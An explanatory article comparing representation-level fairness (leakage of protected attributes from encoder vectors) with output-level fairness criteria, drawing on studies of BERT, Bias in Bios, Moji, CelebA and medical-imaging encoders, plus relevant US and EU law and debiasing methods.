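# Representation-level and output-level fairness in transformer encoders

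## What are representation-level and output-level fairness?

Researchers in machine learning fairness study whether automated systems treat people differently according to a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age. Many of the classifiers they study use a transformer encoder, a neural network that turns text or images into vectors (lists of numbers) without generating text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known encoder for text, and the vision transformer is an encoder for images. A small classifier, called the head, then turns the encoder's output into a prediction, such as a person's occupation or whether a face is smiling.

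Output-level fairness in such a system is a condition on how the predictions, or their errors, are distributed across groups. Representation-level fairness requires the vector to reveal little or nothing about the protected attribute. The same classifier can meet one condition without meeting the other.

### One biography through the pipeline

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) includes a made-up biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. The task is to predict her occupation after the first sentence, which names it, is deleted. The reader still learns that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

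If the encoder is BERT, a tokenizer first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a classification token, CLS, at the front. In the base version of BERT, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector using information from the others, so the vector for "surgery" comes to reflect the nearby words "patient support". The CLS token doesn't represent any word, and its vector in the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. The head uses that summary to compute a score for each possible occupation, and the occupation with the highest score becomes the prediction.

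H is the representation, the vector that the head receives. S is the protected attribute (here female), Y is the true label (nurse), and Ŷ is the prediction. Fairness can be checked first at H, before the head processes it, and then at Ŷ. H probably encodes gender, since the remaining text begins with "She" and BERT was trained to predict hidden words, including pronouns, from their context.

H is the input to the head, but papers differ on where it sits in the model. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) writes the classifier as c(h(x)), an encoder h followed by a head c, and examines the output of h. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) freezes BERT, passes its CLS vector through further layers trained for the task, and takes the last hidden layer as H. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and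 colleagues, 2026) also freezes the encoder but adds small trainable modules inside its layers, and H is the combined vector that reaches the head. BERT's CLS vector may contain much more information about a person's gender than the H that a paper reports on.

### Fairness of the representation

In its strict form, representation-level fairness is statistical independence between the vector and the protected attribute:

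H ⊥ S, or equivalently P(S = s | H = h) = P(S = s) for every group s and every vector h.

Seeing the vector should not change anyone's estimate of the person's group. If half the biographies belong to women, someone who has Nancy Lee's vector should still put the chance that she is a woman at one half. This condition covers every pattern in the 768 numbers, including ones nobody has thought to look for, and no finite sample can prove that it holds. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and follow the usual practice of measuring leakage instead, which is how well an attacker, a classifier trained for the purpose, can recover S from H. Elazar and Goldberg say an attribute has leaked if some classifier can predict it from H with better than chance accuracy, and is guarded if nobody can train such a classifier.

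The condition does not involve Y or Ŷ, so anyone with access to the vectors can test a representation before deciding what to predict from it.

### Fairness of the predictions

Output-level fairness comes in several versions, and the three that recur most often all appear in Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

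Ŷ ⊥ S, or P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

Equalized odds makes the same comparison among people who have the same true label:

Equalized odds, an output-level criterion, requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the sensitive attribute S given the true label Y (Ŷ ⊥ S given Y). When all three are binary, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1, this equates the groups' true positive rates, the share of real positives that the classifier labels positive. With y = 0, it equates their false positive rates, the share of real negatives that the classifier labels positive. Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 condition. Hardt and colleagues motivate it with the example of loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The criterion sets no requirement for people who would default.

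How much these criteria conflict depends on each group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose a tool searches for nurses among 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of the women and 5 of the men are nurses, so the base rates are 20 and 5 percent. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 20 women and 5 men, which satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. To satisfy parity, it would have to miss some women who are nurses or label some men who are not nurses as nurses. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this, and also because a classifier can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each.

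Their own criteria also have a weakness, because they treat the recorded label Y as correct. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) give the example of tools that predict whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. The data record arrests rather than crimes, and there is reason to think that arrests fall more heavily on minority groups that the police watch more closely. Equalizing error rates on these labels does not remove that skew.

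Occupation prediction has many labels, so researchers apply the criteria to one occupation at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a simple word-count classifier, not a transformer, recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons in their test data and 54.5 percent of the female surgeons. It therefore misses equal opportunity for the label "surgeon" by 16.5 percentage points. Shen and colleagues also compare true positive rates for every class. With only two classes, this is equivalent to equalized odds, because the true positive rate of the second class is one minus the false positive rate of the first.

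Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of Ŷ, S and Y. An auditor can check them from a table of predictions, labels and groups, without access to the model, but needs the representation vectors to measure leakage.

### Where the two ideas came from

Output-level fairness is the older idea. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, reviewed earlier classifiers that aimed at equal rates of positive predictions, some trained on altered labels and others with a penalty for discrimination in the training objective. They placed the fairness requirement on the representation instead. They imagined an impartial party converting each person's record into a sanitised representation, and a vendor, who might care only about accuracy, building a classifier on top of it. Their method assigned each person, with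 certain probabilities, to one of K prototypes. The three parts of its training objective pushed the two groups towards equal average probabilities of landing on each prototype, kept the representation close to the original record, and kept the predictions accurate. They hoped such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, also placed the requirement on the representation and aimed at fair predictions on new tasks.

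Hardt, Price and Srebro instead adjust the decisions of a finished predictor, whatever its internals, using only its output and the person's group. They treat the 2013 method as one interesting way of reaching demographic parity, a goal they reject. The two papers differ on what counts as a fair result and on where to intervene. If the head's only input is H, and H is exactly independent of S, the predictions satisfy demographic parity, but real encoders rarely come near exact independence.

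### Leakage and intrinsic bias

The literature often uses the phrase "representation bias" for two different measurements without distinguishing them. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) uses "representational bias" as another name for intrinsic bias, the stereotyped associations in a pretrained model before it is adapted to a task. Some tests of intrinsic bias compare how close the vectors for job titles are to the vectors for male and female words. Others hide a word in a sentence and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she". Doan and colleagues cite work in which BERT tended to link "nurse" with female pronouns and "engineer" with male ones.

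Unlike these tests, which involve no particular person or task, leakage measures how well an attacker can tell Nancy Lee's gender from the vector that an occupation classifier computes for her biography. An encoder could leak heavily but show no stereotype if it registered every pronoun faithfully and still placed "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she". The reverse can happen when a model full of stereotypes feeds into later layers whose training strips gender out. Shen and colleagues stress this distinction. They expected leakage to track unfair predictions more closely than intrinsic bias does, because leakage and predictions both belong to the same trained classifier. Here "representation-level fairness" always refers to leakage, not intrinsic bias.

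### Three datasets and what they record

Much of the evidence comes from three public datasets, and in each, S is a proxy for the characteristic people care about.

**Bias in Bios** holds 397,340 English biographies, which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which range from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. S is binary gender, inferred from the pronouns. They describe it as probably self-identified, since people usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, though they cannot be sure who wrote any given one. They also acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it.

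Women make up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. This differs from the base rate for women, which is the share of women who are surgeons. Men and women could have equal base rates in all 28 occupations only if every occupation had the same proportion of women, and the proportions vary widely. A perfectly accurate classifier would therefore fail demographic parity on this dataset.

The dataset also has a "scrubbed" version, without first names, gendered pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from the scrubbed biographies with up to 68.2 percent accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

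**Moji** consists of tweets, and the task is to tell happy ones from sad ones. Elazar and Goldberg labelled sentiment automatically by selecting tweets with positive or negative emojis and then deleting the emojis. The labels for S come from earlier work by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. Their paper *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) matched 59.2 million geolocated tweets to the racial make-up of the census area, typically 600 to 3,000 people, from which each was sent. A statistical model then used the make-up of the user's neighbourhoods and the user's choice of words to estimate how much of each tweet matched African-American English. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which uses the same corpus, notes that a tweet can score high because of either the user's location or the words themselves. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model placed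 in one category with more than 80 percent confidence, and used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white users.

S in Moji is thus a guess about dialect, used in place of ethnicity. Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy". They note that many African-Americans do not speak the dialect and that some of its speakers are not African-American. Because the label depends partly on the words in the tweet, it is unusually easy to recover from text. Elazar and Goldberg describe their data as an extreme case for this reason.

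The usual training set is deliberately skewed. In Shen and colleagues' version, 40 percent of the tweets are happy and in African-American English, 40 percent are sad and in Standard American English, and the two remaining combinations make up 10 percent each. Happy tweets are therefore 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. In the test set they are 50 percent of both, so a classifier that has learned to treat dialect as a sign of mood will predict happy too often for African-American English and too rarely for Standard American English. Shen and colleagues encode these tweets with DeepMoji, an older recurrent network, and use BERT only for the biographies, so their tweet results don't directly test transformers.

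*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced **CelebA**, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. Fairness studies usually take "Male" or "Young" as S and predict another attribute, such as "Smiling", "Big Nose" or "Wavy Hair". A commercial labelling company supplied the labels. *Fairness GAN* (2018), which uses the dataset, reports that the company's annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 in mainland China. S in CelebA is therefore the gender or age that an annotator perceived in a photograph.

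In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images to check how stable such judgements are. The two labellers disagreed on 23 images for "Male" and 169 for "Young". They disagreed more often on some common prediction targets, such as "Big Nose" (286 images) and "Wavy Hair" (299). Random errors in S tend to shrink the measured differences between groups, so a small gap between young and old faces in CelebA is weaker evidence of fairness than an equally small gap between men and women.

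## What harm does each notion guard against?

Output-level fairness guards against harm from decisions, such as a recruiting tool that overlooks qualified women or a diagnostic system that too often labels ill Black patients healthy. Representation-level fairness guards against harm from the encoder's vectors, since someone may infer a person's group from them or reuse them for a new task and carry a bias into it. A later change to the system may also make its predictions depend on group information that previously had no effect on them.

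### Unequal decisions

Recruiters often browse candidates' websites to work out their occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what would happen if a classifier did this instead. They tested three kinds of classifier, none of them a transformer, on 28 occupations. Each tended to miss a larger share of whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and women's true positive rate minus men's was 0.82 to 0.86. Deleting first names and gendered words lowered it only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

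Errors that follow this pattern enlarge the existing imbalance. Take 1,000 surgeons in the proportions of the test data, 146 women and 854 men. With true positive rates of 54.5 and 71 percent, the word-count classifier finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the men, so women's share falls from 14.6 to 11.6 percent. The same arithmetic holds for any occupation:

(women ÷ men among those found) = (women ÷ men in the occupation) × (women's true positive rate ÷ men's true positive rate)

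For surgeons this gives 0.131 = 0.171 × 0.768. Under equal opportunity the last factor is 1, so the tool keeps the existing ratio and does not make the occupation more balanced.

The effect grows if the people one classifier identifies become the pool for the next. With the same two rates, a second round would leave women at 9.2 percent of the surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap widen as the minority's share fell, in line with the trend across occupations, and found that the imbalances grew over time. They connect this to the idea in political philosophy that people have a duty not to act on the results of past injustice in ways that make it worse. The argument applies only where past discrimination helped cause the imbalance.

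Individuals are affected too. When the researchers removed first names and swapped the gendered words in each biography, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6 to 12.2 percent of people, depending on the classifier. Some female surgeons were classified as surgeons only when their biographies used "he".

### Inferring the protected attribute

Leakage matters when an organisation shares only the vector and withholds the original text or image. A recipient can then collect other examples whose group is known, run them through the same encoder, train an attacker to predict the group from the resulting vectors, and apply it to the shared ones. Anyone who can read Nancy Lee's biography already learns her gender from the word "She", so they learn nothing new from a leaky vector.

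Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed that an attacker can infer a sensitive attribute from an encoder's representations even when the encoder's task has nothing to do with that attribute. They trained a small convolutional network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. An attacker that saw only the network's last-layer vectors identified race with 62.18 percent accuracy, against 42.52 percent for always guessing the most common race. The network had learned general features of faces that also distinguish races, rather than using race as a clue to gender, since the two were almost uncorrelated in the data. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. Attack accuracy stayed between 60.81 and 61.99 percent when they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race.

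Their models predate the widespread use of transformers, but there is more recent evidence from medical imaging. Hospitals and researchers increasingly share vectors instead of scans, partly because vectors are smaller and partly because they hope this will protect patients. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, could infer age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance from the vectors that two chest X-ray models produced. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested five encoders, two of them transformers, on two datasets of brain scans, from 150 and 69 people. They trained each attacker on some patients and tested it on others. The attackers identified recorded sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men)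 of up to 90.9 percent on the larger dataset and 95.5 percent on the smaller one.

Vectors can reveal facts more private than a patient's sex, which is often already known. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital that shares chest X-ray vectors so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. They measured the attacker by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the attribute above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker reached 0.870, so the vectors disclosed treatment history that the diagnosis alone did not. It still reached 0.771 after the researchers applied a standard method for erasing the attribute.

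### Carrying a bias into new tasks

Organisations reuse encoders because one set of vectors can serve many purposes. A bias in the vectors can then affect decisions that nobody considered when training and testing the encoder.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports without labels for particular diseases, on 48 findings in a Spanish dataset. The share of affected patients that the model missed differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the findings. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, it differed by more than 20 points for 45 of them. Some findings had little more than 100 images, so individual gaps are uncertain, but gaps this large appeared in most findings. They also found that the model's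 vectors encode sex, age and race, and suggest that this may explain the gaps, though their results do not establish that it does.

Work on tabular data shows that a representation can lose its apparent fairness when the task changes. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) studied methods usually trained and judged on a single task, such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used the resulting representations for four further tasks in each of two datasets. On some of these tasks, supposedly fair representations produced larger differences in positive prediction rates between groups than classifiers trained without a fairness aim. A custodian who tested only the original task would have overestimated the representation's fairness.

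### Bringing an unused attribute into use

A vector can encode a protected attribute that the current head barely uses. The predictions may then look fair as long as the head and the data stay the same. If an engineer retrains the head, or the population changes, the head can use the attribute as a shortcut.

There is good evidence that encoders can represent attributes that a classifier barely uses. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders, three of them vision transformers, on X-rays from one Boston hospital. They removed the part of each vector that was linearly predictable from an attribute, retrained a linear head and measured how much worse it detected ten findings. An attacker could recover sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the head's AUROC by less than 0.001 on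 average. Race was recoverable at 0.83, and removing it lowered the head's AUROC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the head's AUROC by 0.018.

The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in how much the head depended on the attribute. The encoder made no detectable difference. This suggests that a head could use an attribute that another head, trained on the same kind of vectors, ignored. For example, a head trained at a hospital where race was strongly associated with a diagnosis would be more likely to rely on race. This is a prediction, because Kim and colleagues did not test a second hospital.

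The closest thing to a direct observation comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on biographies without gendered words and then gave it biographies that contained them. Although "she" never appeared in the training biographies, the network gave the word much more weight than a network trained on the full text did. It started from word vectors that already placed "she" near related words, so it could respond to gender as soon as the input contained it. The test shows that a change of data can make a network respond to gender, but not how many people would receive a different decision, because it measured the weight on the word and not the resulting predictions.

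### Who holds the data, the encoder and the vectors

Which of these harms can occur depends on how an organisation divides the pipeline among four roles.

| Role | Usually holds | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data custodian, such as a hospital | Original records, often including S | Measure leakage and alter vectors before sharing them |
| Model builder | The encoder's weights and training data | Change what the encoder learns, for everyone who uses it |
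| Recipient | Vectors, labels for its own task, and sometimes S for some people | Train new heads, or an attacker |
| Auditor | Whatever the other parties supply | Check predictions if given Ŷ, Y and S; check leakage if given H and S |

If an employer fills all four roles and releases only hiring decisions, outsiders cannot infer gender from the vectors because they never receive them. Staff with access to the vectors still can, but they usually have the original applications too. The main risks are that current decisions are unequal and that the system later changes.

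Once vectors leave the custodian, outsiders may be able to infer people's groups from them. An attacker needs some examples with known groups, and these are often easy to get. In He and colleagues' scenario, one participating hospital trains an attack model on its own patients' records and uses it against the other hospitals' patients. Vectors can also leave a device without any deliberate data release. Song and Shmatikov describe systems in which a phone computes the first layers of a model and sends the resulting vector to a remote server. The server never sees the user's photograph, but overlearning undermines this protection.

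When the builder keeps control of the encoder, recipients depend on the builder's choices. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studied an encoder that its builder had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays and offered only through a programming interface, which returns a vector for each image a user submits. Users who discover a bias cannot retrain the encoder, so they can only alter the vectors or the head they place on top.

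McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, argue that accountability can improve when different parties prepare the data, use it and oversee the process. In their arrangement, a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank uses it to decide on loans, and a government authority oversees the process. This resembles the impartial party and vendor that Zemel and colleagues imagined, with a regulator added. Pouget and colleagues describe the same division inside one company, where a single team prepares representations for many others. The leadership can then check the representation once instead of auditing every model, which is a large practical advantage of representation-level fairness.

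That saving depends on the quality of the check. McNamara and colleagues point out that a bank interested only in accuracy would have a reason to test the data with a weak attacker, which would make the data look fair. Even a test run in good faith can mislead because, as Chouldechova and Roth warn, later users may recover the protected attribute with models more powerful than those used to hide it. An auditor therefore needs access to the vectors and the freedom to choose the attacker.

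### Harms outside both notions

Neither representation-level nor output-level fairness corrects biased labels. When arrest records stand in for crimes, for example, equalising error rates leaves the bias in the records in place. Leakage tests do not use the labels at all. McNamara and colleagues note that demographic parity may be the better criterion when past decisions were biased, because it does not depend on the recorded labels. But parity only equalises the rate of positive predictions across groups, and cannot identify the people whose labels are wrong.

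Both notions also depend on which groups someone has chosen to record, because measuring a gap or training an attacker for an attribute requires labels for it. Song and Shmatikov add that the known methods for hiding an attribute require examples of it in the training data, but their networks learned to distinguish races absent from that data.

Testing each recorded attribute separately can also miss harm to groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a system misses 30 percent of ill Black women and ill white men, and 10 percent of ill Black men and ill white women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 20 percent for women, men, Black patients and white patients, so separate tests by sex and race show no gap. A vector can hide a combination in the same way. If one of its numbers is 1 for Black women and white men and 0 for everyone else, that number reveals neither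 sex nor race by itself, but anyone who knows a patient's sex can deduce their race from it. In real systems, Yang and colleagues found higher rates of missed illness among Black women than their separate results for women and for Black patients indicated.

Hiding a protected attribute does not hide the person's identity. In the brain scan study by Bajar and colleagues, the most similar vector in the dataset came from another scan of the same patient up to 99 percent of the time. Membership inference, detecting whether a person's data was used to train a model, is a further risk that needs its own test. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that how strongly chest X-ray vectors encode a patient's demographics did not predict that patient's vulnerability to membership inference.

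### How the law treats these harms

American disparate-impact law concerns outcomes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Under the four-fifths test, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. The test measures demographic parity as a ratio and tolerates some disparity. If a recruiter applied the classifier from *Bias in Bios* to a pool of only surgeons, women's selection rate would be 77 percent of men's, which would fail the four-fifths test.

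Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide age discrimination claim over Workday's applicant-screening software to proceed. Disparate-impact law does not limit what information can be recovered from an encoder's vectors.

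European law covers both kinds of harm. EU equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to inference. Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and certain other characteristics. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data from which such a characteristic could be deduced, such as the name of an official's partner, which could disclose the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a vector linked to an identifiable patient may count as special-category data if it reveals race or treatment history. Article 9 does not list gender or age, so a vector that reveals only those is ordinary personal data.

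The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which gives custodians a reason to argue that vectors are anonymous. Bajar and colleagues cite three criteria for anonymity from the European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines: nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer information about the person. Their attacks succeeded at linking and inference, and they conclude that replacing scans with vectors is not enough to make the data anonymous. Whether vectors are anonymous may also depend on who receives them. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that whether data without names are personal data for a given party depends on whether that party has reasonable means of identifying the people.

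These protections make auditing harder, because auditors need S to measure either kind of fairness. The EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, addresses this problem. The original Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special-category data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The European Commission's amending proposal of November 2025 extended the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. The original conditions require the provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias and forbid it to give other parties access. A hospital or company can therefore test its own vectors for race more easily under this rule than it can give the labels to an outside auditor.

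## How does debiasing representations differ from constraining predictions?

Methods that constrain predictions measure unfairness in Ŷ and adjust the training data, the head or the decision threshold to reduce it. Methods that debias representations measure how strongly H depends on S and change H to reduce that dependence, called leakage. Prediction constraints have no term for leakage, and most representation methods have no term for the gap between groups' predictions.

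### Penalising unequal predictions

The most direct constraint adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For demographic parity it is:

L = L_task(Ŷ, Y) + λ Σₛ P(S = s) Σᵧ |P(Ŷ = y | S = s) − P(Ŷ = y)|

L_task is the usual loss for wrong predictions. The term inside the bars is the difference between how often one group receives prediction y and how often everyone does, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to shrink it. With two equally large groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the double sum reduces to the gap between the groups' positive rates. The faultless nurse-finding tool, which selects 20 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men, has a gap of 0.15. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.30, so training will introduce some wrong predictions to reduce the gap.

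Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, proved that this double sum equals, up to a constant, the Wasserstein distance between the actual joint distribution of Ŷ and S and the one they would have if they were independent. A Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one distribution into another. Here it serves as a general measure of statistical dependence between Ŷ and S. They proved a similar result for equal opportunity.

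Gradient-based training cannot use a penalty on the final predictions, because they jump from no to yes and so provide no useful gradient. Designers usually substitute the predicted probabilities, but equalising average probabilities does not necessarily equalise selection rates. Suppose every woman gets a probability of 0.4, while half the men get 0.8 and the other half 0. Both groups average 0.4, so the penalty is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 the tool selects half the men and none of the women.

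If the encoder is frozen and only the head is trained, H stays unchanged. If the encoder is trained too, the penalty can change H, but only through its effect on the scores.

### Rebalancing the training data

A designer can leave the loss alone and change how much each example counts. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, gave each example this weight:

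w(s, y) = P(S = s) P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

In the skewed version of Moji, happy tweets in African-American English make up 40 percent of the training data. Half of all tweets are happy and half are in that dialect, so each happy tweet in the dialect gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. Sad tweets in the same dialect make up 10 percent and get a weight of 2.5. After weighting, each of the four combinations of mood and dialect counts for a quarter of the data, and dialect no longer predicts mood.

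FairBatch, which Roh, Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the balance between groups during training. For equal opportunity, it compares the two groups' average loss on examples with positive labels after each pass through the data, and samples the group with the higher loss slightly more often in the next pass. FairBatch doesn't change the encoder, the head or the loss function, so it is easy to add to an existing training script.

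FairBatch also appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. In the figures that Leteno and colleagues compiled for Bias in Bios, its balanced accuracy (an average that gives each occupation equal weight) is 82.2 percent, against 82.3 for a classifier with no fairness measure. However, they list BERT as fine-tuned in the FairBatch model and frozen in the other, so fine-tuning may offset part of the loss.

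### Using the protected attribute openly

Hardt and colleagues' method takes a trained classifier and sets a separate threshold for each group. To reach equal opportunity for the surgeons in *Bias in Bios*, an operator could lower the women's threshold until the classifier correctly identifies the same share of female and male surgeons.

Equalized odds is harder to reach, because lowering a threshold raises the true and false positive rates together. For some people, the operator may have to pick at random between two thresholds, which leaves some outcomes to chance. Thresholds also cannot add information, so if the scores separate surgeons from other people less well among women than among men, they can equalize both error rates only by making decisions about men worse.

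This method requires each person's group when it makes a decision. That is a legal problem in American hiring, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex. The method also leaves the representations H unchanged, so an attacker can infer a person's group from them as well as before.

Gate, from Han, Baldwin and Cohn's *Balancing out Bias* (2021), goes further and feeds S into the model. The network has one component that processes everyone and an additional component for each group, which contributes to H only for people in that group. The shared component is meant to learn less about group differences because the group components already handle them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn also reduced bias by changing the group value they gave the model at prediction time.

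Gate deliberately puts S into H, so it is not a method for representation-level fairness. Leteno and colleagues found that combining Gate with rebalanced data lowered balanced accuracy on Bias in Bios from 82.3 to 79.4 percent with a frozen BERT, but raised accuracy on Moji from 72.3 to 74.9 percent. Moji's test set is balanced, so a classifier that stops relying on dialect makes fewer mistakes on it. This gain therefore does not show that fairness would not reduce accuracy in data where dialect and label remain associated.

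### Training against an attacker

Adversarial removal trains the classifier and an attacker at the same time. The attacker a tries to predict S from H, the head c predicts Y from H, and the encoder tries to help the head and hinder the attacker:

min over encoder and c, max over a: L_task(c(H), Y) − λ L_attack(a(H), S)

The attacker maximizes this expression by lowering its own loss, while the encoder minimizes it by lowering the task loss and raising the attacker's loss. Elazar and Goldberg implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attacker, a method from earlier work on adapting models to new domains. The layer passes H through unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the attacker's gradient by −λ, so the updates that would have helped the attacker move the encoder in the opposite direction. One ordinary training run can then update all three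 parts.

Adversarial training is notoriously unstable because the encoder and the attacker each keep changing the problem the other is solving. An encoder can also defeat one attacker without removing the information. Elazar and Goldberg found that after the attacker used in training had fallen to chance accuracy, a new one trained on the finished vectors could still recover the attribute. Later versions use several attackers that have to rely on different features. Another variant rewards the encoder for making the attacker uncertain rather than wrong, because if an attacker is reliably wrong about a binary attribute, reversing its answers reveals the attribute.

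Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, give the formula that explains why one attacker's failure proves so little. For two equally large groups:

accuracy of the best possible attacker = ½ (1 + Δ)

Δ is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of H. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker has 56 percent accuracy, Δ is at least 0.12, but it could be larger because a better attacker may exist. Sinigaglia and colleagues therefore drop the attacker and penalise the difference between each group's distribution and a standard normal distribution, since groups that match the same distribution also match each other.

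Contrastive losses also do without an attacker. The version that Shen and colleagues tested uses this quantity for each example i in a batch:

ℓᵢ = − average over p of log [ exp(hᵢ·hₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(hᵢ·hₐ / τ) ]

Here p runs over the other examples that share a chosen attribute with i, a runs over all the other examples, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when examples that share the attribute have similar vectors. Training lowers the loss for Y, so that nurses' biographies cluster together, and raises it for S, so that women's biographies do not cluster. In the global version, the group term covers the whole batch, which matches demographic parity. In the within-class version, it compares only examples with the same true label, so women's and men's vectors may still differ on average if their occupations do.

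These methods lower accuracy on Bias in Bios by about a point or less. With a frozen BERT, Leteno and colleagues report 81.1 percent for adversarial training, 82.1 for the global contrastive loss and 81.8 for the within-class version, compared with 82.3 for the plain classifier. All of these debiasing methods train H together with a head for one task, so H may have lost information that another task would need.

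### A penalty on vectors that aims at predictions

The method that Leteno and colleagues propose falls between the two families, because it penalises H in order to make Ŷ fairer. They first train a small network to predict gender from BERT's vectors, and freeze it. A second small network then learns to predict occupation, with this loss:

L = L_task(Ŷ, Y) + β W₁( p(H, Z), p(H) p(Z) )

H is the last hidden layer of the occupation network, and Z is the last hidden layer of the gender network. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of real pairs of H and Z and the distribution those pairs would have if H and Z were unrelated. A third network, the critic, estimates this distance. It learns to score real pairs, in which H and Z come from the same biography, higher than shuffled pairs, in which they come from different biographies. The difference between the two average scores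 is the estimate, and the occupation network learns to reduce it.

The method's main practical advantage is that it needs very few labels for S. Leteno and colleagues trained the gender network on 1 percent of the training biographies, and it still predicted gender with 99 percent accuracy. The results were almost the same when they trained it on 8,640 artificial sentences from another dataset and used no gender labels from the biographies.

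On Bias in Bios, balanced accuracy was 82.4 percent with the penalty and 82.3 percent without it. The root mean square (RMS) difference between women's and men's true positive rates across occupations fell from 14.9 to 11.0 percentage points, but an attacker could still recover gender from H with 96.5 percent accuracy, down from 98.0. Raising β from 1 to 100 lowered the attacker's accuracy to 77.7 percent but made the predictions slightly less equal. The difference in true positive rates rose to 12.1 points, and balanced accuracy fell to 81.2 percent.

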